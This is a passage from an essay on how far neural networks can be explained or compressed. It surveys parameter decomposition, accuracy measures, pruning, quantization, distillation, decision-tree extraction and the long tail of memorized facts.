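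A helper network trained alongside the subcomponents takes in the model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a factor between g and 1 and penalizes any change in the model's predictions. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays intact, while one with importance 0 may have any strength from zero to full. Some sets of factors are chosen at random, and others by an adversarial optimizer that searches for the set that changes the predictions most. Training also penalizes one subcomponent that matters on half of all tokens slightly more than it penalizes two that each matter on a quarter, which encourages splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.

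The third requirement rules out decompositions that look perfect but explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example. Each text in the data gets a made-up component that produces the model's output on that text and is marked as important only there. One last component, marked as never important, brings the sum to the original weights. Only one component is then important for each text, and every output is exactly right. But the result is a giant lookup table, which someone could build without looking inside the model and which is useless on a new text. It fails the third requirement because switching on the components for other texts ruins the output.

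So a short description of each input is easy to get if the total description can grow with the data. In AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, a 2025 interview about an earlier version of the method, the host Daniel Filan asked why the training counts the components used on each input and not the total number of components. Sharkey said that keeping the total down is also a goal, and that the training should do this indirectly by favouring components that many inputs share.

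VPD seems to achieve this. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Each time, only 6,500 to 7,000 of them mattered at least once in a million tokens. They ran the same test on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's output given its input. The transcoders used nearly all their dictionary entries, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. VPD's total therefore depends much less on the size the researchers choose than the transcoders' total does.

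### Short for one token, long for the whole model

The model in the study has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed only the about 28 million parameters outside the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. They made 38,912 subcomponents available, of which 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 were in use at a typical position in a text.

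A subcomponent of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers, and a subcomponent of a feedforward matrix (the other kind of matrix in each layer) has 3,840. The lengths below are calculated from the published dimensions.

| What one counts | Numbers it holds |
|---|---|
| The weight matrices themselves | 28 million |
| All 38,912 subcomponents | 121 million |
| The 9,972 live subcomponents | 15 to 38 million |
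| The 205 in use at one position | 0.3 to 0.8 million |
| The helper network | about 540 million |

The range for the live subcomponents depends on how many belong to each kind of matrix. The second layer has 386 in attention and 462 in the feedforward part, and these average about 2,800 numbers each. If the other layers have a similar mix, the live subcomponents hold about 28 million numbers, the same as the weights they describe.

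These results give both sides of the dispute some support. At any one position, the description is 36 to 90 times shorter than the weights. For the whole model, it is about as long as the weights, as Ryan Greenblatt suggested in his "model manual" comment. Sharkey's larger object would record which subcomponents the model used on each of its 52 billion training tokens. Naming 205 subcomponents out of 9,972 takes about 2,700 bits, so the full record would fill about 18 terabytes, compared with 57 megabytes for the weights at 16 bits each.

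Bushnaq and colleagues also use description length to group subcomponents into larger units. They leave out the length of the dictionary because it is counted only once and becomes negligible over a large dataset. This is reasonable for describing what the model does across many texts, but anyone who wants to replace the model has to count the dictionary's full length.

The short description at each position could not replace the model, because finding out which 205 subcomponents are needed requires running the original model and then a helper network eight times as large. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that their case studies show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but don't give the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from the resulting diagrams.

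But the decomposition suggests a smaller model, which would keep all the live subcomponents switched on at every position and drop the rest. This would reduce the second layer from 7.1 million numbers to 2.4 million. The matrix that forms attention queries there has only 15 live subcomponents, so 23,040 numbers would replace 589,824. If the third requirement holds, the smaller layer should behave almost like the original, and a simple experiment could check this.

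The total also depends on how much text the explanation has to cover. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied a forerunner of VPD to the smallest GPT-2, using two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They needed 96 subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size. Suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport and left its answers about other athletes largely unchanged. The 96 subcomponents cover almost nothing else GPT-2 can do, and Christensen and Smith decline to compare their figure with pruning, partly because an attention mechanism with no active subcomponents still gives every earlier token equal weight.

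### How accuracy scores mislead

The length of a decomposition means little without its accuracy, and the usual measures of accuracy give very different impressions. Bushnaq and colleagues report their model's loss with various subcomponents left in, along with the pretraining compute recovered. The loss recovered in the table below is calculated here, relative to a model that gives all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability and has a loss of 10.8.

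| Subcomponents left in | Loss | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All 38,912 | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8% |

The 82% score is for all the subcomponents together, including the dead ones, and shows only that they add up to nearly the original weights. The short description scores 12%, although it seems almost complete by the other measure, recovering 97% of the loss.

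A model learns the most common patterns early in training, and they account for most of the fall in loss. The last 92% of this model's training lowered the loss by about 0.3 units, out of a total fall of about 8. Pretraining compute recovered makes these late gains visible, but it can also exaggerate them. This model trained on almost 800 tokens per parameter, while a common recipe uses about 20, so its loss was probably falling very slowly by the end, and a difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to 18% of the compute. This also makes it hard to compare scores between models trained differently. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries that recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. Their own figures of 8% to 27% are for the whole of a far smaller model.

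The adversarial test is harsher. An optimizer allowed to weaken only the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can move the model's predictions 0.83 units from the original in 20 steps and 40 units in 320 steps. For comparison, giving every token the same probability would move the predictions at most 10.8 units. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore have a large effect on the predictions.

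Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but doubt that complete robustness is desirable. With superposition, every idle mechanism adds a little noise, which mostly cancels. But an optimizer can make the total noise large by removing all the mechanisms whose noise is negative and keeping all those whose noise is positive. Gross and colleagues met the same problem with their attention tables, where the errors were small in practice but large in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call the short description mostly, but not completely, faithful to the mechanism, and they think its brevity usually justifies the lost faithfulness.

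The main disagreement in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* was also about how accurate an explanation needs to be. Sceptics had estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98% of the loss performs like GPT-3.5. They worried that an explanation at 90% would cover only behaviour that already posed no safety concern. Explanations of single parts were well below both figures. Neel Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 that makes the model less likely to repeat certain earlier words. His students' explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect on the loss, and a more specific version recovered 30% to 40%.

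Nanda found the 98% argument compelling but did not accept its conclusion. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 is right, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere.

An explanation that is slightly wrong on every token can get the same score as one that is badly wrong on a few. Suppose that guessing from word frequencies gives a loss 5 units per token higher than the model's. An explanation that recovers 98% of this gap has an average loss 0.1 higher than the model's. One such explanation might be 0.1 worse on every token, which lowers the probability of each right answer by about 10%. Another might match the model on 98 tokens out of 100 and do no better than word frequencies on the other two. If those two tokens are the key step of a proof and the name of a drug, the second explanation fails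 to reproduce the predictions people use the model for.

If Nanda is right, researchers should test explanations on the crucial tokens separately and not rely on the average. He also suggested scoring an explanation by how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 it accounts for. The reply was that this only rescales the old measure, so researchers still have to decide what score is high enough. Nanda conceded that he would be notably less optimistic about the field if it needed to reach 99%. He expected models to be a big stack of boring heuristics that interact in complicated ways.

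### Explanations in English

A subcomponent is not an explanation until somebody can say what it does. Many have roles that are easy to state. In the second layer, one responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and a third to newlines and the ends of texts. Another two, active on nearly every token, together direct attention to recent words. Removing the pair's contribution destroys this attention in several attention heads at once.

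Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model write eight-word labels for 10,000 subcomponents, or 80,000 words in total. At 10 to 40 bits per word, the labels take 140 to 570 times fewer bits than the 28 million weights of the model they studied, at 16 bits each. This is a larger reduction than the factor of 100 in Greenblatt's "model manual" comment. But a label such as "conjunctions" leaves out the thousands of numbers that determine exactly what the subcomponent detects and what it adds to the output, so the labels would count as a compressed version of that model only if it could run on them.

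Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to run part of a model using natural-language explanations. They trained a transcoder to imitate the feedforward block in the sixth layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The transcoder had 32,768 entries, with 32 active on each token. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each entry based on texts that activated it. A second language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then used each explanation to predict how active the entry should be on the last token of a new text. The researchers put these predictions into the Pythia model in place of the entries' real activations.

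Although it covered only one of the model's twelve feedforward blocks, the transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a Pythia model a quarter of the way through training. With every entry simulated from its explanation, the loss matched that of a model 10% to 15% of the way through. Deleting the block's output raised the loss by about as much, so the explanations contributed almost nothing.

Most of the trouble came from false alarms. Only about one entry in a thousand should be active on a given token. If the simulator is right about 99% of the inactive entries, it still switches on more than 300 that should be off, ten times the correct number of active entries. Paulo and Belrose measured an accuracy of about 80% on inactive entries, which would mean some 6,500 false alarms per token. They tried to correct this by rescaling the predictions so that each entry was active as often as it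 should be. That removed many false alarms but also switched off entries that should have been on. When they rescaled with the true distribution of activity, the rewritten model did beat deletion. They expect a larger calibration sample to have the same effect, but it was too expensive to try.

In the comments on Sharkey's agenda, Greenblatt said he would bet that mild improvements to sparse autoencoders would not yield succinct, human-understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of a component's training compute. Paulo and Belrose's result supports his prediction. The 82% for all of VPD's subcomponents does not contradict it, because a complete set of matrices is neither succinct nor understandable.

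The failure is weak evidence that no short explanation exists. The first language model wrote each sentence from texts on which the entry was active, a task that hardly required it to distinguish the entry from similar ones. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing it pairs of closely related entries to bring out the differences. More specific explanations would be longer, but they could grow considerably and still take fewer bits than the block's weights. If the 32,768 sentences average 15 words, they come to about half a million words, or 5 million bits at 10 bits per word, while the block's 4.7 million weights take up 75 million bits.

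Even perfect explanations would not have made the model smaller. The rewritten block still needs the transcoder's 25 million output weights, five times as many as the whole original block has. It also needs an interpreter 50 times the size of the Pythia model to answer 32,768 questions for every token.

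## How far do pruning, quantization and distillation shrink networks?

Unlike Paulo and Belrose, engineers who want a small model rarely start from explanations. They delete weights, round them off, or train a smaller network, and then check the average score on standard tests. Judged by that score, most trained networks can be made smaller, often much smaller, and engineers found hardly any of these reductions by understanding what the network was doing.

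### How the methods work

Pruning starts by scoring every weight. The simplest score is the weight's size, on the assumption that a weight near zero does little. Wanda, a common method for language models, multiplies the weight's size by the typical size of the input that reaches it. Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives inputs of about 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 receives inputs of about 3. Pruning by size would delete the 0.2 weight first. Wanda would delete the 0.5 weight first, because its score is 0.05 and the other's is 0.6. The software measures the inputs by running the model on a small calibration set, which may contain only 128 passages of text (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*). It then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero, and engineers may retrain the rest.

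Setting scattered weights to zero shrinks the file by less than the share of weights removed, because the file must also store the positions of the remaining weights. If 90% of the weights are zero and the rest take 16 bits each, the file needs 1.6 bits per original weight for the values and another 0.47 bits for the positions. This makes it about 7.7 times smaller, rather than ten times. Ordinary chips are also slow at skipping scattered zeros.

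Deleting whole layers avoids both problems. In *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) look for a run of layers whose input and output point in nearly the same direction, which suggests that these layers change little. They remove the run and connect the layers on either side. This leaves the activations entering the next layer at the wrong scale, so the researchers insert a single matrix to correct it.

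Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few levels, at most 16 with 4 bits. Software usually splits the weights into groups of about 128 and gives each group its own spacing between levels. If the levels run from −7 to 7 steps and the largest weight in the group is 0.7, the spacing is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. But if one weight in the group is 7, the spacing is 1 and every weight between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero, so good methods treat such outliers separately. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping explain in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) that early methods minimized the error in the weights, while newer ones minimize the error in each layer's output on sample text. When only the weights are quantized, the chip converts them back to a more precise format before multiplying, so the number of arithmetic steps does not fall. The model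 may still run faster, because fetching weights from memory takes much of the time and weights with fewer bits load faster.

In distillation, a small network called the student learns from the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, illustrate what these probabilities add with a picture of a BMW. The label says only "BMW". A teacher might give BMW a raw score of 10, garbage truck 3 and carrot −4. The network turns its scores z into probabilities with the formula

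q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. For these three scores the formula gives:

| Training target | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher at T = 1 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 | 0.0000008 |
| Teacher at T = 5 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

At T = 1, the teacher assigns garbage truck about 1,100 times the probability of carrot, but both probabilities are too small to have much effect on the student's loss. At T = 5, they are large enough to affect it. Another photograph of a BMW might get 0.3 for garbage truck, so the student also learns which cars look more like trucks, even though both photographs have the same label.

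### Large to train, small to run

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A network with about half as many parameters made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone, but only 74 when also trained on the large network's probabilities. The smaller network was therefore big enough to do the task nearly as well, but training on labels alone had not found the right weights. The comparison is a little unfair because only the large network was trained with extra measures against memorization, which benefited the smaller network only through the large network's outputs.

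In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one parameter, which sets how readily the network answers "3", the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. In speech recognition, they distilled ten networks of equal size into one network of that size. It kept more than 80% of the improvement from averaging the predictions of all ten.

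Pruning shrank networks by a similar amount. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) started with a digit-reading network of 266,000 weights. They trained it, deleted the smallest 20% of the weights in most layers, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained again. After about 15 rounds, the network had roughly 9,600 weights, 3.6% of the original number, and was still as accurate as the original. But when they gave the same remaining connections new random starting values, the network was already less accurate than the original with 21% of its weights left.

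Frankle and Carbin called the small networks that train well "winning tickets". They also conjectured, without testing it, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks, and so are more likely to contain one whose initial weights happen to train well.

A network can therefore need far more weights to learn a function than to compute it. About 9,600 weights were enough to read the digits, but Frankle and Carbin found out which weights to keep, and which starting values they needed, only by training the full network repeatedly. Even if an advanced model has a short explanation, finding its function may have required the complex system that Hendrycks and Hiscott thought would then be unnecessary. Companies may run large networks only because nobody has found small ones that perform as well.

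### What current language models can lose

With a good method, storing a language model's weights at 8 bits barely lowers its average accuracy. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports minimal losses at 8 bits and much more variable ones at 4 bits. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 76 quantized versions of models from five families and found that the damage at the same bit width ranged from almost none to severe, depending on the model's size, the method and the task.

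Sometimes the quantization method matters more than the number of bits. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. Eight bits can hold everything that four can, so the low score must come from how the software did the rounding.

Below 3 bits per weight, methods differ even more. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3-8B at 16 bits averages 72.5% on seven tests, where guessing would score about 25%. At roughly 2.5 bits, an older method scores 46.2% and the best method, a newer one, scores 67.4%. The older method therefore keeps 45% of the model's lead over guessing, and the newer one keeps 89%. A minimum length for an explanation of this model would have been too high if it were based on the older result.

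Deleting weights without retraining does more damage. Xu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B with a method called SparseGPT and measured how much of its original score it kept, averaged over general language, common sense, code and mathematics:

| Weights deleted | Score kept, calibrated on web text | Score kept, calibrated on a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 98% |
| 40% | 82% | 91% |
| 50% | 62% | 79% |
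| 60% | 40% | 59% |

The mixture contains equal shares of text for the four abilities. With 60% of the weights removed, changing the calibration text moved the average on two common-sense tests by less than 3 percentage points. But calibrating on web text preserved 0.4% of coding ability, while calibrating on the mixture preserved 52%. The point at which a model "begins to lose performance" therefore depends on which tests are averaged.

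Networks can be pruned much further if they are retrained. In *The Unseen Frontier*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) deleted 90% of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B and got a perplexity 7.8 times lower than the best earlier method. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so their loss was about 2 units lower. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) improves on earlier methods at every pruning level from 70% to 99%, and reports a version of LLaMA-2-7B that takes 6.2 times less memory and produces text 3.2 times faster. These are large improvements over earlier pruning methods, but they don't show that a language model can lose 90% of its weights without performing worse.

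Performance also starts to drop early when engineers remove larger pieces. Chen and colleagues removed five of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B and kept 94% of its score on question answering, or 95% after a brief distillation. In *GPTailor*, Su, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed a quarter of Llama-2-13B's parameters and kept about 97% of its performance. They used software to search for the best way to drop layers, merge them, or take them from versions of the model trained further for code or mathematics.

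A pruned model is often far from the smallest one that could get its score. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average score of 66.5% for Qwen3-32B after 50% pruning, which leaves roughly 16 billion parameters. The unpruned Qwen3-4B scores 65.4% with a quarter as many. Looking only at the pruned model could therefore lead someone to overestimate how many parameters a score of about 66% requires.

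No such threshold applies to distillation, because the student is a new network whose score depends on its design and training data as well as its size. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that researchers should assume distillation loses something, and that a student's score alone is weak evidence of success.

Current methods can cut a language model's storage by a factor of about four with a small average loss in performance, and by a factor of about six with a clear loss. These savings are far below the factors of 100 and 1,000 that Greenblatt guessed for explanations, but they don't rule those factors out, because compression methods are still improving.

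### Do larger or longer-trained models have less room?

If training keeps adding information to the weights, a model that trains for longer should need more bits per weight. Kumar and colleagues reported such a pattern in 2024. According to *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025), they found that quantizing a finished model does more damage the more data it has trained on.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think the cause is mostly the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and which engineers usually lower towards the end of training. They quantized hundreds of saved copies of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from rounding to 4 bits rose quickly at the start, then stayed fairly constant for trillions of tokens until the learning rate began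 to fall, when it shot up.

They also trained their own models with 160 million parameters on between 10 and 100 billion tokens. Once the learning rate had come down, rounding damaged all the models about equally, despite the tenfold difference in data. Averaging the weights of several versions of a model made it easier to quantize.

The training schedule can change the number of bits a model needs even when the data stay the same, so that number is a poor guide to how much the model has learned. The schedule may also have caused the increase in bits that Urdshals and colleagues saw during training, which tracked their learning coefficient.

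The evidence seems to conflict on whether larger models tolerate compression better. *Towards Green AI* finds that they usually tolerate 4-bit weights better. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* finds the same for pruning. After 20% pruning, Qwen3-32B's performance drops by 1.0 percentage point and Qwen3-4B's by 2.4. But Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, conclude that compression that is nearly harmless in small models can be harmful in large ones.

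Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia models on something narrower than average performance: completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A small set of attention heads finds the right name and raises its score. Gupta and colleagues switched these heads off one after another until the heads' direct contribution to the score lead of "Mary" over "John" had dropped by 0.5 units. They then measured how far the lead itself had dropped.

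The lead did not drop at all in the model with 410 million parameters, because other parts of the network made up for the damage, but it dropped by 0.38 in the model with 12 billion. Part of the difference comes from heads that suppress the favoured name. When the signal for "Mary" weakens, these heads suppress it less, which restores some of the lead. They suppress it much more in the smaller model to begin with, so easing off can restore more of the lead there. When Gupta and colleagues rounded only the name-finding heads to 4 bits, 55% of the loss in contribution reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. When they deleted half of all attention heads at random, they found no steady trend with model size.

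The lead was about 4.3 units in both the smallest and the largest model, so losing 0.38 would seldom change the answer. Gupta and colleagues also compared models at equal damage, whereas benchmark comparisons are made at equal compression. The same rounding may do less damage to a large model. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, the damage stayed below the target of 0.5 even after they had rounded 170 heads to 4 bits. Larger models may therefore be damaged less by a given amount of compression, yet repair a smaller share of that damage.

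The repair also complicates explanation. If pruning a part of a network hardly changes the output, the result doesn't show whether the part was unused or whether other parts took over its function.

### Are pruned networks easier to explain?

Almost all of these methods work without any account of what the weights do. Wanda needs only a multiplication and a sort, and the search by Su and colleagues uses only test scores. One exception, mentioned by Gupta and colleagues, is Task-Circuit Quantization, which identifies the weights that matter for a chosen task and stores them in more bits than the rest. Understanding has so far contributed little to compression, but researchers have also asked whether compression contributes to understanding, because if surplus weights obscure a simple mechanism, deleting them should make it easier to see.

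Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image network. They counted the units that respond to a recognizable concept, such as a texture or an object, by comparing the image areas that activate each unit with areas that people had labelled. As they pruned the network, the count stayed about the same until only 17% of the weights were left, then fell at about the same point as accuracy. The surplus weights apparently neither obscured the concepts nor helped to represent them.

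Recognizable units are only part of an explanation, which also has to cover how they work together. To study this, Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, searched a vision transformer for class circuits. A class circuit is a small set of nodes (individual activations or attention components) that reproduces most of the network's decisions about one class, such as "American alligator", when every other node is fixed at its average. In the intact network, a circuit contained 15% of the 74,160 nodes on average. After Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the network, the circuits were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points larger.

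The pruned circuits had three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. Pruning also grouped the weights into more clearly separated clusters. The pruned network would have seemed simpler to someone who looked only at its weights, although its decisions involved at least as many parts as before.

Training a network to be sparse from the start seems to work better. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept most weights at zero throughout training. According to Zhang's summary, the smallest circuits for simple tasks had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss, and Gao and colleagues could often say what the parts stood for. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make a finished model sparser by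 training it further to pass information between fewer pairs of tokens.

But Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser improved interpretability and reduced capability, and that making the model larger improved the trade-off between the two. A model built for short explanations may therefore need to be larger than an ordinary model of the same ability, at least if weights set to zero count toward its size. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is very small by current standards.

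### Does a student copy its teacher?

A distilled student can match its teacher's accuracy yet give different answers, so matching accuracy alone does not show that the teacher's function fits in a smaller network. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often student and teacher give the same answer.

How often two networks agree depends on their accuracy as well as on whether one has copied the other. If one network is right on 95% of inputs and another on 75%, they must agree on at least 70%. A network that is right on 55% can agree with the first on at most 60%. To separate copying from accuracy, Stanton and colleagues also compared each teacher with a student trained by a different teacher.

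The most informative experiments used students with the same design as their teachers. On handwritten digits, with a small network and plenty of images, the student agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a larger network agreed with its teacher far less often, even with many extra images. With few extra images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it must have failed to copy some of the teacher's mistakes.

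Lack of capacity cannot explain why students failed to match teachers of the same size, because a student with its teacher's weights would have been a perfect copy. Stanton and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training procedure, since students disagreed with their teachers even on the images used for distillation. If training can miss a perfect copy in a network of the same size, its failure to find a good copy in a smaller network is weak evidence that no good copy exists.

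*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) repeated the comparison with more than 4,000 trained networks for images, sound and text. It added a control in which the "teacher" gives every answer the same probability, so its outputs contain no information about the task. Students trained with this control often had the best accuracy. Part of the benefit of distillation must therefore come from discouraging overconfident answers. Real teachers made students more similar to them in some settings, but often only slightly.

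Where students did copy the teacher, their agreement with it rose more on its mistakes than on its correct answers. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety problem, because a student may pick up a teacher's faults more readily than its strengths. Some of the asymmetry may be because independently trained networks already agree on most of the inputs the teacher gets right, which leaves little room for agreement to rise on those inputs.

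Other studies differ on how much a student's accuracy depends on copying its teacher closely. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that on small datasets, students that agree more with their teacher also gain more from distillation, though none agrees completely. For language models that follow instructions or solve math problems, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak link between how closely a student's responses resemble its teacher's and how well the student performs.

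Most students can therefore replace their teachers on a task without being output-faithful to them, like the three rules that can replace COMPAS. A small student that scores well shows that a small network can do the task, but reproducing the teacher's exact function, including its particular mistakes, may still require a much larger one.

### When known structure makes extraction cheap

Distillation usually treats the teacher as a black box, although whoever has the teacher can also look inside. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, works out when this helps. The theory starts with a source model f, a class of simpler models, and inputs x from an input distribution. The aim is to find a g in the simpler class with a small

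error(g) = probability that g(x) ≠ f(x)

Ordinary learning has the same aim, but the learner gets only examples of f's outputs. In distillation, the learner can also run f on any input and read its weights.

Suppose a network reads 1,000 yes-or-no inputs but its answer depends on only five of them. Learning such a function from noisy examples probably takes at least about 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, steps, because no known method does much better than trying every set of five inputs. Extracting the function from a trained network is easy. We can start with two settings of the 1,000 inputs that get different answers, and in one of them flip half of the inputs where the two differ. If the answer changes, we search the flipped half next, and otherwise the other half. About ten halvings isolate one input that matters. Finding all five this way takes about 50 runs of the network, and another 32 runs give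 the answer for every combination of their values. The result takes about 80 bits to write down, however many parameters the network has.

Boix-Adserà's main result concerns decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Even someone who can run the network on any input may be unable to extract the tree efficiently, because the problem is NP-hard in general. The result therefore adds an assumption about the network's internal structure, called the linear representation property. Let φ(x) be the list of all the network's internal activations on input x. The property holds if, for every step g of the tree, there are weights w of limited size with

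w · φ(x) = g(x) for all x

A step here is a combination of answers along a path, such as "input 7 is on and input 31 is off". The property means that a weighted sum of the activations shows whether the combination is true.

The algorithm builds up the combinations one condition at a time. It tests whether a weighted sum of the activations can reproduce each candidate, extends the candidates that pass, and drops the rest. It then assembles a tree from those that passed. With 100 inputs, there are about 1.3 million combinations of three conditions, but for a tree with 11 nodes, the algorithm needs at most about 2,200 tests if only the tree's own steps pass. When all inputs are equally likely, its running time is polynomial in the size of the tree and the number of inputs. For other input distributions, the time can grow exponentially with the tree's depth. Boix-Adserà also ran the algorithm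 on deep networks trained to imitate decision trees and recovered the trees.

This is the clearest case in which partly understanding a network makes it easy to shrink. The tree is an explanation that can be run, and the 11-node example can be written in about 50 bits. Its steps also correspond to quantities inside the network, so it is closer to being mechanism-faithful than an ordinary distilled student is.

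Boix-Adserà calls the general approach "Learn first, distill later". Training a flexible network to find the function takes most of the computation, and extracting a simpler model afterwards takes little. But extraction works only if a simpler model exists and somebody has guessed what kind it is. Boix-Adserà does not expect arbitrary networks to have useful simple versions, and notes that many networks learn functions no small decision tree can compute. For a language model, nobody yet knows what kind of simpler model to look for.

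## Do rare cases take up most of a network's parameters?

A language model may not have a much simpler version, because a lot of what a capable network learns is arbitrary. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. These facts don't follow from a general rule, and nobody is born knowing them. The same is true of facts about thousands of other kinds of object, so a network with human-like abilities has to store many facts individually.

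Lillicrap and Kording also compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. For Go, they knew of no compact way to judge a position. They call the rules for playing Go well heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still hold a lot of information about how to play better. They expected a system that does many things as well as people do to be harder to compress than one that only plays Go.

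Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that brains can be summarized the way physics summarizes a gas, where temperature and pressure describe the combined motions of many atoms. That summary works because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose the effects of their past. Each brain cell, however, may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. The same argument would apply to a network whose weights each record something different.

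These examples make it plausible that the world limits how far a network can be compressed, but they don't show how much of the network's storage goes to rarely needed facts. A simple calculation gives a first estimate.

### A few facts answer most questions

Suppose a network stores a million facts of equal length, and people ask for them in proportion to 1/rank. The second most popular fact then comes up half as often as the first, and the thousandth comes up a thousandth as often. This pattern is called Zipf's law. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey, report that the information in web text roughly follows a law of this kind. The share of questions that the k most popular facts answer is

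share(k) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ (ln k + 0.577) / 14.39

| Most popular facts stored | Share of full storage | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The least used 90% of the facts take up 90% of the storage but are needed for only 16% of the questions. An account of the 10,000 most used facts would be one hundredth as long as the full list and would still cover two thirds of ordinary use.

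The result depends heavily on how quickly demand falls. The top 1% of facts answer only 10% of the questions if demand is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, but 99% if it is inversely proportional to the rank to the power of 1.5. The calculation also leaves out everything that isn't a separate fact, such as grammar and arithmetic, which help with a huge range of inputs and take up an unknown part of the network.

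### The cost of not memorizing

A network could save space by ignoring rare cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out how much accuracy it would lose by doing so. He counts an example as memorized if the network labels it correctly after training on it, but would probably mislabel it if it were left out of the training data.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many small groups, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle. In a training set of n examples, many groups appear only once. Some of these groups have a frequency of about 1/n, so getting them right improves accuracy on future inputs. Others are so rare that they will probably never appear again. A learning algorithm can't distinguish the two kinds of group from a single example, so it has to memorize the useless examples to keep the useful ones.

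If the labels are correct, the theorem implies that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × S

where S is the expected number of examples that appear once in training and that the learner still gets wrong. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a group that has turned up exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a group, and E is the average over the frequencies that groups can have.

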